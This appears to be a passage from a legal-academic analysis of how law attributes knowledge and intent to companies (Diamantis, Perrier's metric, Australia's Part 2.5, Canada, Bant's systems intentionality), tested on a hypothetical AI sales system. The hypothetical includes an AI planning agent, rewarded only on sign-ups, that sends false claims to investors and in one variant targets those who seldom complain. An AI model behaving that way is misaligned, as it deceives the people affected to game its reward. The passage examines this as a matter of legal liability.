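Some philosophers reply that Otto's notebook is a tool and not part of his mind. Diamantis can largely avoid that dispute, because a legislature could adopt his rule for practical reasons without settling what a mind is. But then his argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, about companies escaping liability, and the philosophy is closer to an illustration of the rule than a reason to adopt it.

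A more serious difficulty with parity is that the same behaviour can come from different states of mind. A human sales team that tells investors a fund has never lost money may be lying or may have misread a spreadsheet. A court cannot decide what software "knew" by asking what employees who behaved the same way would have known, because behaviour alone does not establish even what employees knew. A long pattern helps, since people rarely keep making the same profitable mistake after being corrected. But the court then needs evidence that the correction reached whoever was speaking.

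The thesis could also count too much information as a company's knowledge. Otto uses his notebook every day, while a company may keep millions of documents that nobody will ever read again. Diamantis's earlier *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019) accepts that information alone is not knowledge, since a person can have all the information needed to answer a question without knowing the answer. It objects that existing rules either treat none of a company's information as knowledge or risk treating all of it as knowledge.

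### Putting a number on knowledge

A company might be said to know a fact if it could establish that fact quickly and reliably. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) turns this idea into a formula. A company can find things out using its data, search indexes, language models, procedures for checking answers and other resources, and any usable combination of these is a "pipeline". The formula scores each pipeline from 0 to 1 for a particular fact, and the highest score is the company's "organisational knowledge metric" for that fact.

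The table defines the terms, with invented values for the checking model's work in the investor-messages case. The symbols are slightly simpler than Perrier's.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| φ | The fact in question | At least 10% of sampled messages contain false claims |
| T | Expected time, or other cost, of establishing the fact | 2 minutes |
| τ | A reference time, chosen to suit the context | 10 minutes |
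| r | Error rate in finding the right records | 0.02 |
| g | Error rate in any text the system generates from them | 0.05 |
| v | Error rate in the final check | 0.10 |
| θ | The score needed for knowledge | 0.70 |

If the three kinds of error are independent, the pipeline's total error is

E = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.162.

Its score is

s = (1 − E) ÷ (1 + T/τ) = 0.838 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.698.

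If this is the company's best pipeline, the company's score is 0.698, just below the threshold, so the company does not know that the messages are unreliable. If the reference time were 20 minutes, the score would be about 0.762 and the company would know, even though nobody there would have done anything differently.

Perrier connects the scores to legal states of mind. A company has actual knowledge if it has run a pipeline that scores above a high threshold, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one that meets a standard of reasonableness. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a pipeline that is almost instant and almost certain to be right. It is reckless if it relies on a system despite evidence that the system is unreliable, and negligent if it never builds the means to learn about important risks. A separate index for judging negligence measures the weighted share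 of important facts that the company can establish.

Perrier would estimate the error rates cautiously from test results. If a checker was wrong in 5 of 100 tests, one of the paper's formulas puts its true error rate at no more than about 17%, with 95% confidence. A company would keep these figures in a "validation certificate". The certificate is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because American courts already consider error rates when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and it would help show how easily a company could have learned the truth.

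The metric gives odd results as a definition of knowledge. If investigators took a month to uncover a fraud and the whole board read their report, the board would plainly know about the fraud, but the investigation would score almost zero if the reference time were ten minutes. The score also doesn't depend on what the pipeline found. In one of Perrier's examples, a manufacturer's monitoring shows that a medical device fails twice as often as its safety limit allows, and Perrier takes the resulting low score to show that the device is unsafe. But under the paper's formula, a fast and accurate test scores highly whatever its result.

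Perrier tested the model on two imaginary companies that searched the same 62 invented documents for evidence on four questions. Some documents used euphemisms, such as "market harmony" for price fixing. LegacyCorp searched for keywords, while ModernCorp searched by meaning and used a language model to check the results. ModernCorp scored 0.83 on every question. LegacyCorp missed necessary documents on two questions and scored zero. On the other two it made no errors, but it was slower, so it scored 0.62 and 0.63, below the threshold of 0.70.

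On the question about actual knowledge, LegacyCorp took 5.90 seconds and ModernCorp took 2.06. Both found the right documents, but only ModernCorp counted as knowing their contents. A court seems unlikely to decide guilt on a difference of less than four seconds.

In a further test, LegacyCorp's search time rose from about 6 seconds for 60 documents to more than 100 seconds for 1,000, while ModernCorp's barely changed. Perrier's simulation assumed that the times would grow in roughly this way. The zero scores also reflect a coding choice, since missing any necessary document counted as total failure. Perrier calls the simulations toy models and offers them as illustrations. They show that the formula can separate a fast, accurate system from a slow or unreliable one, but not that 0.70 is the right threshold or that the law should equate knowledge with fast, reliable access.

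### The unopened log

The log is an intermediate case between the insurer's email and the clerk's understanding of that email. The information is on a server, where anyone with access could read it in minutes, but nobody has read it and the planning agent does not use it.

Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the company did not actually know what was in the log, because neither the engineer nor anyone running the system had learned it. It probably had constructive knowledge, since a reasonable company that installs a checker would look at the results. Lord Mance's approach would help an investor who wanted to undo an investment, because anyone who saw a message and the records that contradicted it would realize at once that the message was wrong. Under either judgment, a criminal court would still have to look for a person who knew or who saw the risk.

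Diamantis's argument leads to two answers. By the standard of Otto's notebook, the log is not part of the company's mind, because nobody consults it or uses it to think. But parity means treating the checking model like a human who does the same job. A human checker who found false claims in 12 messages would know about them, and in the United States her knowledge would count as the company's. The check takes place before the clerk approves the messages, so on this reasoning the company knew about the false claims in those 12 when it sent them. It would also have been aware of a substantial risk that messages outside the sample contained false claims. A court would still have to connect the checking model's knowledge to messages that other parts of the company wrote and sent.

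Perrier's model would also treat the log as actual knowledge if the checking model was fast and accurate enough, because the company had run the check and the definition does not require anyone to read the result. This differs greatly from ordinary law, which treats an unread report as evidence of what a person could have known.

If the planning agent instead had access to the log and learned to send the flagged claims only to investors who seldom complain, the information in the log would determine whom the company misled, even though nobody had read it. Treating that information as the company's knowledge would be much more reasonable than treating every unread file that way, because the company would be using it.

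### Fewer logs or unread logs

A rule about when logs count as knowledge also affects whether companies keep them. If everything in a log counts, the investment company would have been safer without the checking model, because it would have sent the same false messages but had no record of them. A cautious lawyer might advise it to check fewer messages or delete the results sooner. If a log counts only once a person has read it, the company can keep the checking model, tell regulators about it and make sure no senior staff see the results.

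A manager is wilfully blind if she switches off the checking model, or tells staff to stop sending her its alerts, because she suspects what it will find. But wilful blindness does not cover a company that never set up alerts because nobody thought about them, or one that deleted its logs on a routine schedule before anyone suspected anything.

Perrier's metric could make the first problem worse. Better search and checking can only raise a company's score, so a company that invests in them becomes responsible for knowing more. Perrier would treat a company that fails to invest as negligent, but that company would still be better off if the offence requires knowledge or recklessness.

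Diamantis proposes a more promising test in *Toward More Efficient Corporate Knowledge*. It depends mainly on "effort" and "obviousness". Effort is what it would cost the company to set up a system that put one employee with enough authority in a position to know the fact. Obviousness is the extent to which similar companies gather such information. A related essay, *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*, describes the aim as balancing what information systems cost companies against the harm corporate misconduct does to society.

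On this test, the investment company would probably count as knowing what the log contained, because it would have cost almost nothing to set up an automatic email to the sales director whenever the checking model found false claims in more than, say, 2% of messages. The case would be stronger if other investment companies read their own checking results. Deleting the log would not help the company much, because the test depends on what it could cheaply have found out, whether or not it kept a record. A small firm facing an unusual risk would have a better argument that it did not know.

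Like aggregation, though, the test can treat carelessness as knowledge. Here the carelessness is failing to set up an inexpensive alert. The test may be a sensible basis for compensating investors, or for an offence of failing to monitor an AI system, but it would be a poor fit for section 89.

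## Corporate culture as a source of fault

Identification, respondeat superior and aggregation all start from what people at the company knew or intended. Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code also lets a prosecutor establish the company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence.

Parliament passed the Code in 1995, and Part 2.5 has applied to federal offences since 15 December 2001 unless another statute excludes it. According to *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020), a report by the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), the officials who designed Part 2.5 thought the *Tesco* test "unrealistically narrow". They thought it fair to hold a company responsible for how it chose to operate, including its policies and work habits.

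### What Part 2.5 provides

Federal offences have physical elements, such as conduct and its circumstances, and most of these have a matching fault element. In an offence of knowingly making a false statement, the statement and its falsity are physical elements, and knowing that it is false is a fault element. Part 2.5 has separate rules for attributing each kind of element to a company.

Under section 12.2, a physical element of an offence counts as the company's if an employee, agent or officer commits it within the actual or apparent scope of their employment or authority. The person's rank does not matter, and different people may commit different physical elements.

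Section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness. It attributes them to a company that "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the commission of the offence". The section lists four ways to prove this, without ruling out others:

| Route | What the prosecution proves |
|---|---|
| Board | The directors carried out the conduct with the required fault, or authorized or permitted the offence |
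| High managerial agent | The same of someone whose conduct "may fairly be assumed to represent the body corporate's policy" |
| Culture of non-compliance | A corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach |
| No culture of compliance | The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance |

The board and managerial routes resemble the identification doctrine. A company can defend itself under the managerial route by proving that it used due diligence to prevent the offence, but it has no such defence under the culture routes.

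Corporate culture means "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company generally or in the part of it where the relevant activities take place. A sales department can therefore have its own corporate culture.

Section 12.4 of the Code expressly allows aggregation for negligence. Even if no individual was negligent, a court may find the company negligent by viewing the conduct of its employees, agents and officers as a whole. Evidence of negligence can include poor supervision or a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information" to the people who need it. The conduct must fall so far short of reasonable care, and create so high a risk, that it deserves criminal punishment.

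### How a prosecutor would prove a culture

The Code's designers gave the example of a factory whose workers know they will be dismissed unless they meet production schedules, which they can do only by breaking the law, for instance by removing the safety guards from machines. They thought the company would be guilty of intentionally breaching safety legislation, and a poster telling staff to keep the guards on would be a weak defence.

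In a 2002 book on prosecuting companies, Jonathan Clough and Carmel Mulhern suggested looking for evidence of a company's official culture in its minutes, memoranda and policy directives. For evidence of its unofficial culture, they suggested calling witnesses who knew the company well enough to describe what it really expected.

Section 12.3 makes it relevant whether a high managerial agent had authorized a similar offence before, and whether the employee who committed the offence reasonably believed or expected that such a manager would have allowed it. The Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence*, part of a guide for practitioners, explains that prosecutors can use these factors to show that a company's unwritten rules allowed conduct that its written rules prohibited.

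A compliance programme is evidence for the defence, but judges have been wary of programmes that exist mainly on paper. In a 2020 penalty case against a financial planning company, Justice Lee, who later decided *Bekier*, called a culture of compliance "an amorphous concept" and said it had to go beyond "simply putting in place expensive 'systems'".

### Whether a human being must still be at fault

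Lawyers disagree about how far the culture routes extend. Eric Colvin, a criminal law scholar, argued in 1995 that a company's culture could contain the fault element even if no individual had it. On that view, Part 2.5 would cover cases where a company does harm but nobody there has a guilty mind.

The Attorney-General's Department rejects this reading in its guide. Suppose a construction company neglects safety and a crane driver carelessly kills a rigger. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence. But if a bad safety culture could also count as an intention to kill, the same facts would make the company guilty of murder. The Department sees no way to separate the two crimes except by asking what the driver intended. It concludes that some human agent must have had the required fault, and that the culture provisions then attribute that fault to the company, however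 junior the agent.

This reading avoids the murder problem, but it makes the culture provisions of little use. The prosecution would have to prove that an employee was guilty, as under the American rule, and also that the corporate culture was bad.

Clough and Mulhern read the section much more widely. They argue that once the prosecution proves that the company authorized or permitted the offence, the court must attribute whichever fault element the offence requires. That would erase the difference between intending a harm and being reckless about it. The ALRC takes a middle position, under which the company's authorization or permission must itself amount to intention, knowledge or recklessness. The same factory could tacitly authorize its staff to breach safety rules on purpose, or only to take an unjustifiable risk of injuring someone.

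A 2016 Victorian case, *Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions v Brady*, gives some support to the view that no one person needs to have committed the whole crime. The court observed that the Code, unlike the common law, does not require the physical and mental elements to be coupled. But the section refers to the "commission of the offence", which suggests that somebody must have committed one.

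### Why prosecutors have hardly used it

These questions remain open because courts have rarely considered the provisions. In 2020 the ALRC knew of only one case on the culture routes, *R v Potter & Mures Fishing* (2015). Prosecutors in Tasmania accused a fishing company of dishonestly influencing a federal official, and alleged that it had failed to maintain a culture of compliance. Chief Justice Blow held that section 12.3 covered intention, knowledge and recklessness but not dishonesty, and directed the jury to acquit. The federal prosecution service said in 2020 that it was relying on corporate culture in other ongoing cases.

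A large part of the explanation is that Part 2.5 often does not apply. The ALRC reviewed 25 federal statutes important to companies and found that most expressly excluded it, including laws on tax, fisheries, telecommunications, consumer credit and superannuation (Australia's retirement savings system). When Parliament excluded Part 2.5 from the fisheries legislation in 2001, the official reason was to keep the existing law working as before. A parliamentary researcher asked what policy justified giving up the new provisions, but later Parliaments do not seem to have pursued the question.

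Most of these statutes use a rival model taken from section 84 of the Trade Practices Act 1974. It attributes to the company the conduct and state of mind of a director, employee or agent acting within actual or apparent authority. Like respondeat superior, it reaches junior staff. Lawyers know it well, and prosecutors find it easier to use, though a 1990 government review described it as too draconian as a general rule. Its weakness is that it requires a single individual to have had the guilty state of mind.

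Even where the culture routes apply, they are hard for a prosecutor to use. To get from a bad culture to a particular fault element, the prosecutor must prove several steps, each beyond reasonable doubt. People consulted by the ALRC worried that this complexity would lead juries to acquit. The company may also have changed since the offence, which makes its earlier culture harder to reconstruct.

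Companies are rarely prosecuted for serious crimes under any model. Courts in New South Wales finalized 46 charges of dishonest conduct over financial products and services in the decade to June 2019, none of them against a company. The summary version of the ALRC's *Corporate Criminal Responsibility* (2020) reports that prosecutors withdraw significantly more charges against companies than against individuals accused of corporate crimes.

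### Reform proposals and what followed

The ALRC recommended one standard attribution rule for federal crimes, with exceptions only where an offence needs them. It gave the government two versions of the rule to choose from.

One ALRC option would keep the route based on a culture of non-compliance and amend the rest of section 12.3. The company would need to have authorized or permitted only the "relevant physical element", which would separate its fault from any individual's. The managerial route would cover every officer, employee and agent acting within authority, and the company would have a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions. The option would remove the route based on a missing culture of compliance, because the ALRC thought it inappropriate to make prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that such a culture did not exist.

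The other version would adopt the Trade Practices model and add the same defence. It would be simpler, but the ALRC acknowledged that this version could not cover a corporate failure for which no individual had the required state of mind.

The Attorney-General presented the report to Parliament on 31 August 2020 (ALRC, *Corporate Criminal Responsibility Inquiry Final Report Released*, 2020). Governments have no deadline for responding to such reports (ALRC, *Annual Report 2024–2025*, 2025) and sometimes act on them many years later. Legal 500's guide to Australian white-collar crime (2025) still uses "high managerial agents", the phrase the ALRC wanted to replace, when describing section 12.3.

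However, Parliament has given the culture routes a new use. Since 1 January 2025, it has been a crime for employers to underpay staff intentionally (Lyras, Bartlett and colleagues, *Watch out! Jail time now in play for wage thieves*, 2025). Part 2.5 governs companies' liability for this offence (employment department fact sheet, DEWR, *Compliance and enforcement*, 2023), which differs from other parts of the same Act (Thomson Reuters, *Closing Loopholes criminal wage theft laws can jail bosses*). The law firm Russell Kennedy advises that a company may be guilty even if its board and executives did not know of the specific underpayment.

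Wage theft could also become an early test of whether a company's culture can make it criminally at fault for what its automated systems do. Honest miscalculations are not crimes, so a payroll program that drops overtime by mistake would not make the employer guilty. But if payroll staff kept reporting the error and their managers kept telling them to leave it, a prosecutor could argue that the company had a culture of tolerating underpayment.

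Parliament took a different approach to foreign bribery. Best Lawyers reports that since September 2024 it has been an offence for a company to fail to prevent such bribery.

### Who acted when the software sent the messages?

An Australian prosecutor probably could not use the culture routes against the investment company, because the messages concern investment products and Part 2.5 does not apply to offences under the financial services chapter of the Corporations Act. ASIC has asked for that to change. To test the provisions, suppose that Part 2.5 governed an offence worded like section 89, which requires a false statement made knowingly or recklessly.

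The prosecution would first have to satisfy section 12.2, which requires an act by an employee, agent or officer. Software wrote the messages and selected their recipients, and existing law treats software as a tool, not an agent. In *Caught in the Act*, Kerr lists computer programs among the ways banks act that do not fit easily within rules of corporate responsibility.

The approving clerk offers a way around the problem because he releases each batch of statements to investors as part of his job. His failure to read them is relevant to fault, but section 12.2 does not cover fault. A human check would therefore make the company easier to prosecute, even if it did nothing to improve accuracy.

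If the company removed the clerk, the prosecution would have to argue that the engineer or the sales director made the statements by setting up the system that sent them. It could also rely on section 12.1, which applies the Code to companies with any modifications "made necessary" by the fact that the defendant is not an individual. The ALRC thinks this gives courts some flexibility when the other rules are inadequate. But a court might hesitate to use such general wording to add software to a list that Parliament limited to employees, agents and officers. The ALRC's proposed amendment to section 12.2 would add "any person" acting at the direction or with the consent of someone on that list, which would cover a contractor but not a program.

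The same gap affects strict liability offences. Section 10.1 can excuse a defendant if a "nonhuman act or event" beyond its control brought about the physical element and the defendant could not reasonably have been expected to guard against it. Section 12.6 stops a company from using this defence to blame its own employees, agents or officers, but has no equivalent rule for the company's software. A company that could have switched the system off would still find the defence difficult to argue.

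### AI settings as a policy, rule or practice

The definition of corporate culture suits automated work well because it covers rules and practices as well as attitudes, and does not require them to be written down in ordinary language.

| Fact | Best description | Connection with the false statements |
|---|---|---|
| The planning agent's score depends on sign-ups alone | Rule | It rewarded false claims that won investors |
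| The sales director has a sign-up target | Policy | Weak, since most sales teams have targets |
| The clerk approves batches unread | Practice | It let false claims reach investors |
| Nobody opens the checking model's log | Practice, especially if opening it was someone's job | It left false claims uncorrected |

The scoring rule is the strongest item, because it governed every message. The company might reply that one engineer chose it and nobody else knew, but that reply is weak if choosing it was his job, since companies often leave staff to write the rules for their own area. The company would have a stronger defense if the rule was a default setting in a vendor's product that nobody at the company had noticed.

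Prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, could be just as important. If the drafting agent's prompt said never to mention losses, a court could treat that instruction like a memo to human sales staff. A prompt that prohibited false claims would help the defence, but not much if the company kept rewarding only sign-ups and never looked at the results.

Treating the pattern of false messages as the "course of conduct" that makes up the corporate culture would be circular, because the prosecution would be relying on the false statements to prove that the company had authorized them.

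The culture must also have "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, so identifying a rule or practice is not enough. The company did not direct anyone to lie, and it is hard to tolerate something without being aware of it. "Led to" is easier to prove, because it seems to require only a causal link, and the scoring rule did lead to the false claims. The alternative route, failure to maintain a culture of compliance, fits even better, because nobody had to open the log or report the rise in complaints. The ALRC would repeal that route.

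The Code makes it relevant whether the employee who committed the offence expected managers to approve of it, but this would be of little use to a prosecutor here. The planning agent had no such expectation. The clerk expected managers to approve of his not reading the messages, which is different from expecting them to approve of lies.

Whether this culture makes the company reckless depends on which reading of section 12.3 a court adopts:

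| Reading | What is needed besides the culture | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Clough and Mulhern | Nothing more | Guilty |
| ALRC | The company's authorization or permission must amount to recklessness | Arguable |
| Attorney-General's Department | A human agent who committed the offence recklessly | Not guilty, unless someone such as the engineer foresaw the risk and made the statements |

On the ALRC's reading, the checking model would be the prosecution's best evidence. A company that samples its messages for false claims has a procedure that treats such claims as a real danger. Sending the messages without opening the results looks more like taking a known risk than failing to consider it. The difficulty is that no one in the facts is identified as having been aware of the risk at the time.

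Part 2.5 would make more difference if the head of compliance had read the log and said nothing while the sales director innocently carried on. His knowledge cannot be combined with her conduct under the United Kingdom's senior manager test. Under section 12.3, he could be a high managerial agent who tacitly permitted the offence, and the clerk's release of the messages would be the act. The company would then have to prove due diligence, and it would again be open to argument whether anyone must have committed the complete offence.

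### Canada's senior officers

Canada also moved away from the directing mind, but it still requires fault on the part of an individual. Section 22.2 of its Criminal Code, added by a 2003 reform, applies to offences that require fault other than negligence. An organization is a party to such an offence if a senior officer, intending at least partly to benefit it, takes part in the offence; has the guilty state of mind and directs others to do the prohibited act; or knows that a representative of the organization is committing or about to commit the offence and fails to take all reasonable measures to stop it.

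Canadian courts have interpreted "senior officer" broadly. The ALRC cites a construction company that was liable for the actions of a site supervisor, whom a project manager had hired. An organization can also be liable when a senior officer directs someone else to act, even if the person who acts is innocent. If the sales director had read the log and told the clerk to keep approving batches, her knowledge and his act would be enough to make the company liable.

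On the original facts, however, the Canadian rule leads to the same result as the senior manager test. The sales director is almost certainly a senior officer, but the prosecution would still have to prove that she was reckless. Bad reward settings and unread logs could help prove that she was aware of the risk, but they could not substitute for that awareness.

### Vagueness and the missing intent

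Robert French, later Chief Justice of Australia, called the Code's definition of corporate culture "extraordinarily wide and vague". Chief Justice Blow complained in the Mures case that a single rule or policy could count as a culture, which for software could mean a single line of code. The ALRC would address this by making "attitudes", "policies", "rules" and "practices" plural in the definition. The change would help the investment company little, since the prosecution could point to several rules and practices that worked together.

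Defenders of the provisions reply that corporate culture has become a more familiar idea. The law firm Allens told the ALRC that official inquiries into banks and other financial companies had given "culture" a clearer meaning. Judges also regularly assess culture when they sentence companies. In cartel cases against two shipping companies, Nippon Yusen Kabushiki Kaisha and Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha, a judge found that price-fixing and similar conduct appeared to be part of the culture. But both companies had pleaded guilty, and the evidence of culture was largely that senior managers knew about the cartel and hid it. The cases therefore do not show that a jury could rely on culture to find that a company had a guilty mind when none of its managers did.

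AI may make the vagueness objection less serious. A jury has to infer an attitude from what people remember, but a scoring rule or prompt is written down and often dated, so the company can usually dispute only what it meant.

The objection about intent is harder to answer. The Code's designers thought culture served the same function in a company as intent does in a person, and the criminal law scholar Brent Fisse has argued that a policy of breaking a particular law is the corporate equivalent of intending to break it. Their argument works well for the factory, because its workers could meet the schedule only by removing the guards. A sign-up target is different, because the investment company could have met it honestly. The company's settings show that it wanted investors and did little to check whether its messages were true, which is evidence of recklessness at most.

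The words "led to" cover some cases in which even a finding of recklessness would be too severe. Suppose a company tested its system carefully, read every log and stopped the messages on the day it found the first false claim. Its scoring rule would still have led to that claim. If this were enough to attribute fault, the company would in effect be strictly liable, with no due diligence defence, for a crime that is supposed to require a guilty mind. The ALRC's reading avoids this by requiring the authorization or permission to amount to the fault that the offence specifies.

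A narrow reading also has a drawback. Elise Bant, a law professor who supported keeping the culture provisions, told the ALRC that rules based on individual minds may encourage companies to spread knowledge and responsibility so thinly that nobody is guilty. To address this problem, she has since developed systems intentionality, a way of finding a company's intent in the systems it uses.

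## Reading intent from a company's systems of conduct

Courts usually infer people's intentions from their actions. Bant, in *Catching the Corporate Conscience* (2022), argues that a company's state of mind likewise shows in its systems, policies and practices. Under her theory, systems intentionality, the company's knowledge and intentions also exist in them, because the company has no mind behind them. A court that accepts the theory does not have to find a guilty director or add together what different employees knew.

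### From a system to a state of mind

A system of conduct is a set of coordinated steps that a company uses to get something done, such as a bank's procedure for approving loans. Employees, contractors and software may each carry out some of the steps. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, looks at what the company does in practice, which may differ from its written policies. She counts the steps it leaves out, its software's default settings and its response when something goes wrong as part of what it does.

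Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Systems exist for a purpose, so a company that uses one is acting deliberately. The bank means to make loans. This is general intent.
2. Whether the company also meant a particular result is a question of specific intent, which a court reads objectively from the features of the system. If the bank pays staff for each loan and has removed its income checks, a court might conclude that it meant to lend to people who could not repay.
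3. The court takes the company to know the critical features that make the system work. Otherwise the right steps would have to come together in the right order by coincidence.
4. Because such a coincidence is unlikely, a company that blames an accident or a mistake must prove it.

Bant illustrates this with a cook who follows a cake recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake, and specifically to bake a cake. This is true even if a food processor beats the eggs, or a hired carer folds in the flour while secretly hoping to ruin the cake. The cook must also know the steps, since people rarely make a cake by chance.

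Suppose a cook claims to be following a classic cake recipe but produces pancakes. Bant starts from the steps the cook took, which look like a pancake recipe, and treats the missing ones, such as creaming the butter and sugar, as choices. The cook can still prove a mistake, for example by showing that the food processor broke down or that a relative sabotaged the mixture. But if the same thing keeps happening and the cook changes nothing, the conclusion that the cook wanted pancakes becomes "irresistible".

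Unlike the cook, a company cannot fall back on memory or intuition, so it depends even more on its systems. It also has no private thoughts for a court to infer, so the court interprets its conduct, much as it would interpret a contract. If an employee daydreams while carrying out a step correctly, the daydreaming is therefore not evidence of what the company intended.

### The college that removed its safeguards

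Two judges used this kind of reasoning in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a civil case about a private college that sold online diplomas. At times its courses cost between A$13,000 and A$20,000. Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid a student's fees to the college, and the student owed the government the fees plus 20%. The debt for each unit arose on its "census date", two weeks after the unit began, and students could withdraw without charge until then. The college kept the money whether or not the student ever studied.

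Outside agents recruited more than 90% of the students and earned a 20% commission when students passed their census dates. Some agents misled people about the debt, and some enrolled people who lacked the reading skills or computer access to take the course. The college recorded more than 200 complaints between 2014 and 2016.

It had two safeguards. About 48 hours after a person applied, staff phoned them without the agent present to check that they understood the debt and could do the course. Before the first census date, staff also withdrew students who had not gone online and could not be reached. In May 2015, about half of the enrolled students were leaving before that date, largely because of this withdrawal procedure. Another company, Sero, had run an online campus for the college without such checks, and the college had seen that about 85% of the students who passed the first census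 date there had never logged in.

By mid-2015, enrolments were falling and agents were complaining that the process was difficult. On 7 September the college dropped both safeguards. Agents could now start the checking call themselves at enrolment, with the applicant beside them, and staff stopped withdrawing students they could not reach.

| | About 10 months before | About 3 months after |
|---|---|---|
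| Course enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Enrolments that passed the first census date | 806 | 6,032 |
| Share of those with no login | 27.9% | 86.5% |
| Share of those that did not complete the course | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Fees claimed and kept | A$7.4 million | A$54.2 million |

The college stopped enrolling students in December 2015 because of a new government cap on loans, but it kept claiming fees for existing students until September 2016.

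The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, sued under section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits "unconscionable" conduct in trade. Roughly, this means conduct so far outside accepted commercial standards that it offends conscience. The section can apply to a "system of conduct" even if the court identifies no particular victim. The college replied that it had never intended its agents to misbehave. It said it had only accepted a greater risk that they would, and that it still investigated complaints and dismissed agents for misconduct.

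The college lost at trial, on appeal by two judges to one, and then before all seven judges of the High Court of Australia. The court also found that Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, had been knowingly concerned in the conduct from the day the safeguards ended, which made the parent liable too. According to Sprintlaw's *Selected cases*, the Federal Court imposed substantial penalties in 2025 on the college, its parent and a senior individual.

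### Whether the college intended the harm

Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot thought the ACCC did not have to prove that the college intended its agents to misbehave. A court applying section 21 can consider anything that was reasonably foreseeable, and here the misconduct was already an ordinary part of the business. They accepted a "real" difference between intending agents to cheat and intending to increase revenue while agents were cheating. But either way, the college had taken advantage of the students by keeping them enrolled and claiming their fees.

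Justice Gordon went further and found that the college did intend the harm. "Corporations 'think' and act through systems," she wrote, citing Bant. The old process had cost the college and its agents money by removing unsuitable students, so dropping it would restore revenue by keeping more of them past the census date. She inferred that the college intended this result. In her view, a system can also imply knowledge, because a business that makes money only by exploiting vulnerable customers must know that such customers exist. Evidence of a system can include pay rules, scripts, audit results, patterns of harm and "default settings on automated programs".

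Justice Edelman reached the same result by a narrower test. A company can act or have an intention through a system built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". If an act by an automated process or an employee arises out of that system, the law can treat it as the company's own. He had hinted at this in *Kojic* when he discussed procedures that keep everyone ignorant.

He also distinguished intention from foresight. People intend what they choose, whether as an end or as a means. A fugitive who boards a plane from London to Manchester intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place he wants to be. Similarly, the college did not want its agents to cheat, but it chose a system that made money by enrolling more misled and unsuitable students. On this reasoning, the ACCC did not have to show that any individual had made that choice.

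This step was easier than it will often be because many people at the college knew what was going on. Before the change, one manager had written to the chief executive stressing that both safeguards were important, and the chief executive admitted the ACCC's allegations shortly before trial. Edelman said that a company can intend something no individual intended, but the court did not have to apply this to a company whose staff were unaware of the harm.

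### How far other courts must follow the decision

Lower courts must follow the reasoning that a decision depends on. Justices Gleeson and Beech-Jones adopted Gageler and Jagot's reasons for rejecting the college's argument about intention. Four of the seven judges therefore decided that issue without finding any intention in the college's systems, and the result did not depend on what Gordon and Edelman said about corporate intention.

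Their reasoning still has support beyond two votes. Justice Steward agreed, for Gordon's reasons, that the conduct was unconscionable. Beech-Jones endorsed Gordon's account of section 21, including her general remarks on systems but not the next paragraph, in which she infers what this college intended. Gleeson agreed with Gordon's analysis of what "unconscionable conduct" means, without specifying paragraphs. The number of judges matters because Australian courts are expected to follow the considered remarks of a High Court majority even when the result did not depend on them. Bant says only that it is "arguable" that Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed the relevant reasoning. That caution seems right, particularly outside section 21. Edelman wrote that the principles had far-reaching consequences for criminal law, but the court was not deciding a criminal case.

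At least one later case, the High Court tax case *Automotive Invest* (2024), falls outside consumer law. Bant cites it in discussing how courts identify a company's state of mind. In consumer law, the ACCC has often pursued related companies through statutory provisions that make others liable for a company's breach. *Wake up call for related entities in Emma Sleep judgment* (Serrano and Qayyum, 2025) describes a case against the Emma Sleep group as part of that pattern. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Beacon Products Pty Limited (in liq)* (2026), Justice Halley of the Federal Court of Australia considered whether two companies' systems for selling cleaning products and printer ink broke the consumer law. Their representatives had processed orders that customers had never made. All three cases are civil, so none tests whether a system can supply the guilty mind for a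 crime.

### The argument that English law is moving the same way

Australian decisions do not bind English courts, but Cheong argued in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* (2026) that English courts have already begun to reason about systems without saying so. He relies on three cases about whether a parent company owed a duty of care to people harmed by a subsidiary's operations. In *Chandler v Cape* (2012), a parent was liable to a subsidiary's employee who had been exposed to asbestos. *Vedanta* (2019) concerned pollution from a Zambian copper mine, and *Okpabi* (2021) concerned oil spills in Nigeria. The parent's role in running or supervising the subsidiary's operations was important in each case. Cheong thinks the Australian decision in *Productivity Partners* gives English judges the vocabulary to explain this reasoning, and that they can use it without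 disregarding each company's separate legal identity.

The cases support part of this argument, because they show English judges examining how a group of companies organizes its work instead of looking for one guilty director. But they are negligence cases, which do not require intent or knowledge, and in *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* the court decided only that the claims were arguable enough to proceed. Holding that a parent company's safety policies can create a duty of care is also much weaker than holding that its policies can contain an intention to deceive.

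In *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, a response to the Law Commission's review, Bant and Faugno (2024) presented corporate culture and systems intentionality as part of a regulator's "essential toolkit". Parliament instead used the 2026 Act to extend the senior manager test to every criminal offence, and that test still requires a guilty individual.

### Who must have adopted the system

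Bant objects to Edelman's requirement of senior authority because it seems to cover only systems that senior people formally approved, and many practices develop without that approval. A company might train staff in a bad practice and pay bonuses for it while its directors were unaware of it. If only senior authority counted, the company could disown the practice, and courts would again have to look for a guilty director. Bant would accept that a company has adopted a system if the system's long use shows that the company tacitly authorized it.

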